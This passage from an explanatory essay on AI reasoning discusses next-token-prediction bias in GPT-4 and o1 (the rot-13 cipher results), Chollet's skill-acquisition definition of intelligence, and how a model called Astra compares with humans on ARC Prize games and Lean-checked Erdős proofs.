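Pass@k also helps explain the Erdős results. Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts, but one success was enough because Lean can confirm a correct proof. Succeeding a third of the time is much less useful in subjects where answers are hard to check.

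### Traces of next-token prediction

If pretraining still shapes how these systems reason, their mistakes should tend towards probable text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression*, using tasks in which the probability of the answer should not matter. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. With a shift of 13, "Hello" becomes "Uryyb", and the decoding procedure is the same for every message. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one.

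A system that combines evidence with expectations will behave like this if it decodes the evidence poorly. Suppose a model's decoding favours the correct word over a wrong one by 4 to 1, but the wrong word is 20 times as probable in ordinary text. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. If the model's decoding favoured the correct word by 1,000 to 1, the same expectations would still leave the odds at 50 to 1 in favour of the correct word.

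In 2024 McCoy's group repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason with reinforcement learning. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable or the task was common, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

These results favour a mixed explanation, since reinforcement learning reduced the bias without removing it. o1 is an old model, and Astra may have less of the bias or none. The Erdős problems wouldn't reveal the bias in any case, because Astra could run Lean while it worked. If it tried a familiar but invalid step, Lean would reject the step and Astra could try something else.

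### How much experience a new skill takes

All of these tests measure skill. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can raise it to any level with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. By this standard, Block's lookup table has no intelligence, however good its conversation, because it never learns anything.

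ARC Prize applies the idea by counting actions. It had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to separate people from AI even after models could finish the games. It found instead that once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

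Less than a year earlier, Sutskever had said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. On these games that no longer holds, if we count only experience gained after the game starts. But Sutskever was comparing how much practice people and models need to become good at something, and action counts leave out any practice before the game. Chinchilla, for example, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Someone who listened to speech at 200 words a minute, day and night for 80 years, would hear about 8 billion words, less than a hundredth as many. Action counts also leave out thinking. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's cheapest run through the benchmark cost over $17,000.

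Astra's intelligence under Chollet's definition therefore depends on which experience is counted. Astra learns a new game as efficiently as people do, but it needed far more experience than they did to become able to. How much of that experience resembled the games is unknown. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* similarly suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

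Research is a harder test because researchers have to come up with precise questions themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, though finding the right question is often harder. Training on checkable answers may help less with finding questions, because no program can check whether a question is worth asking.
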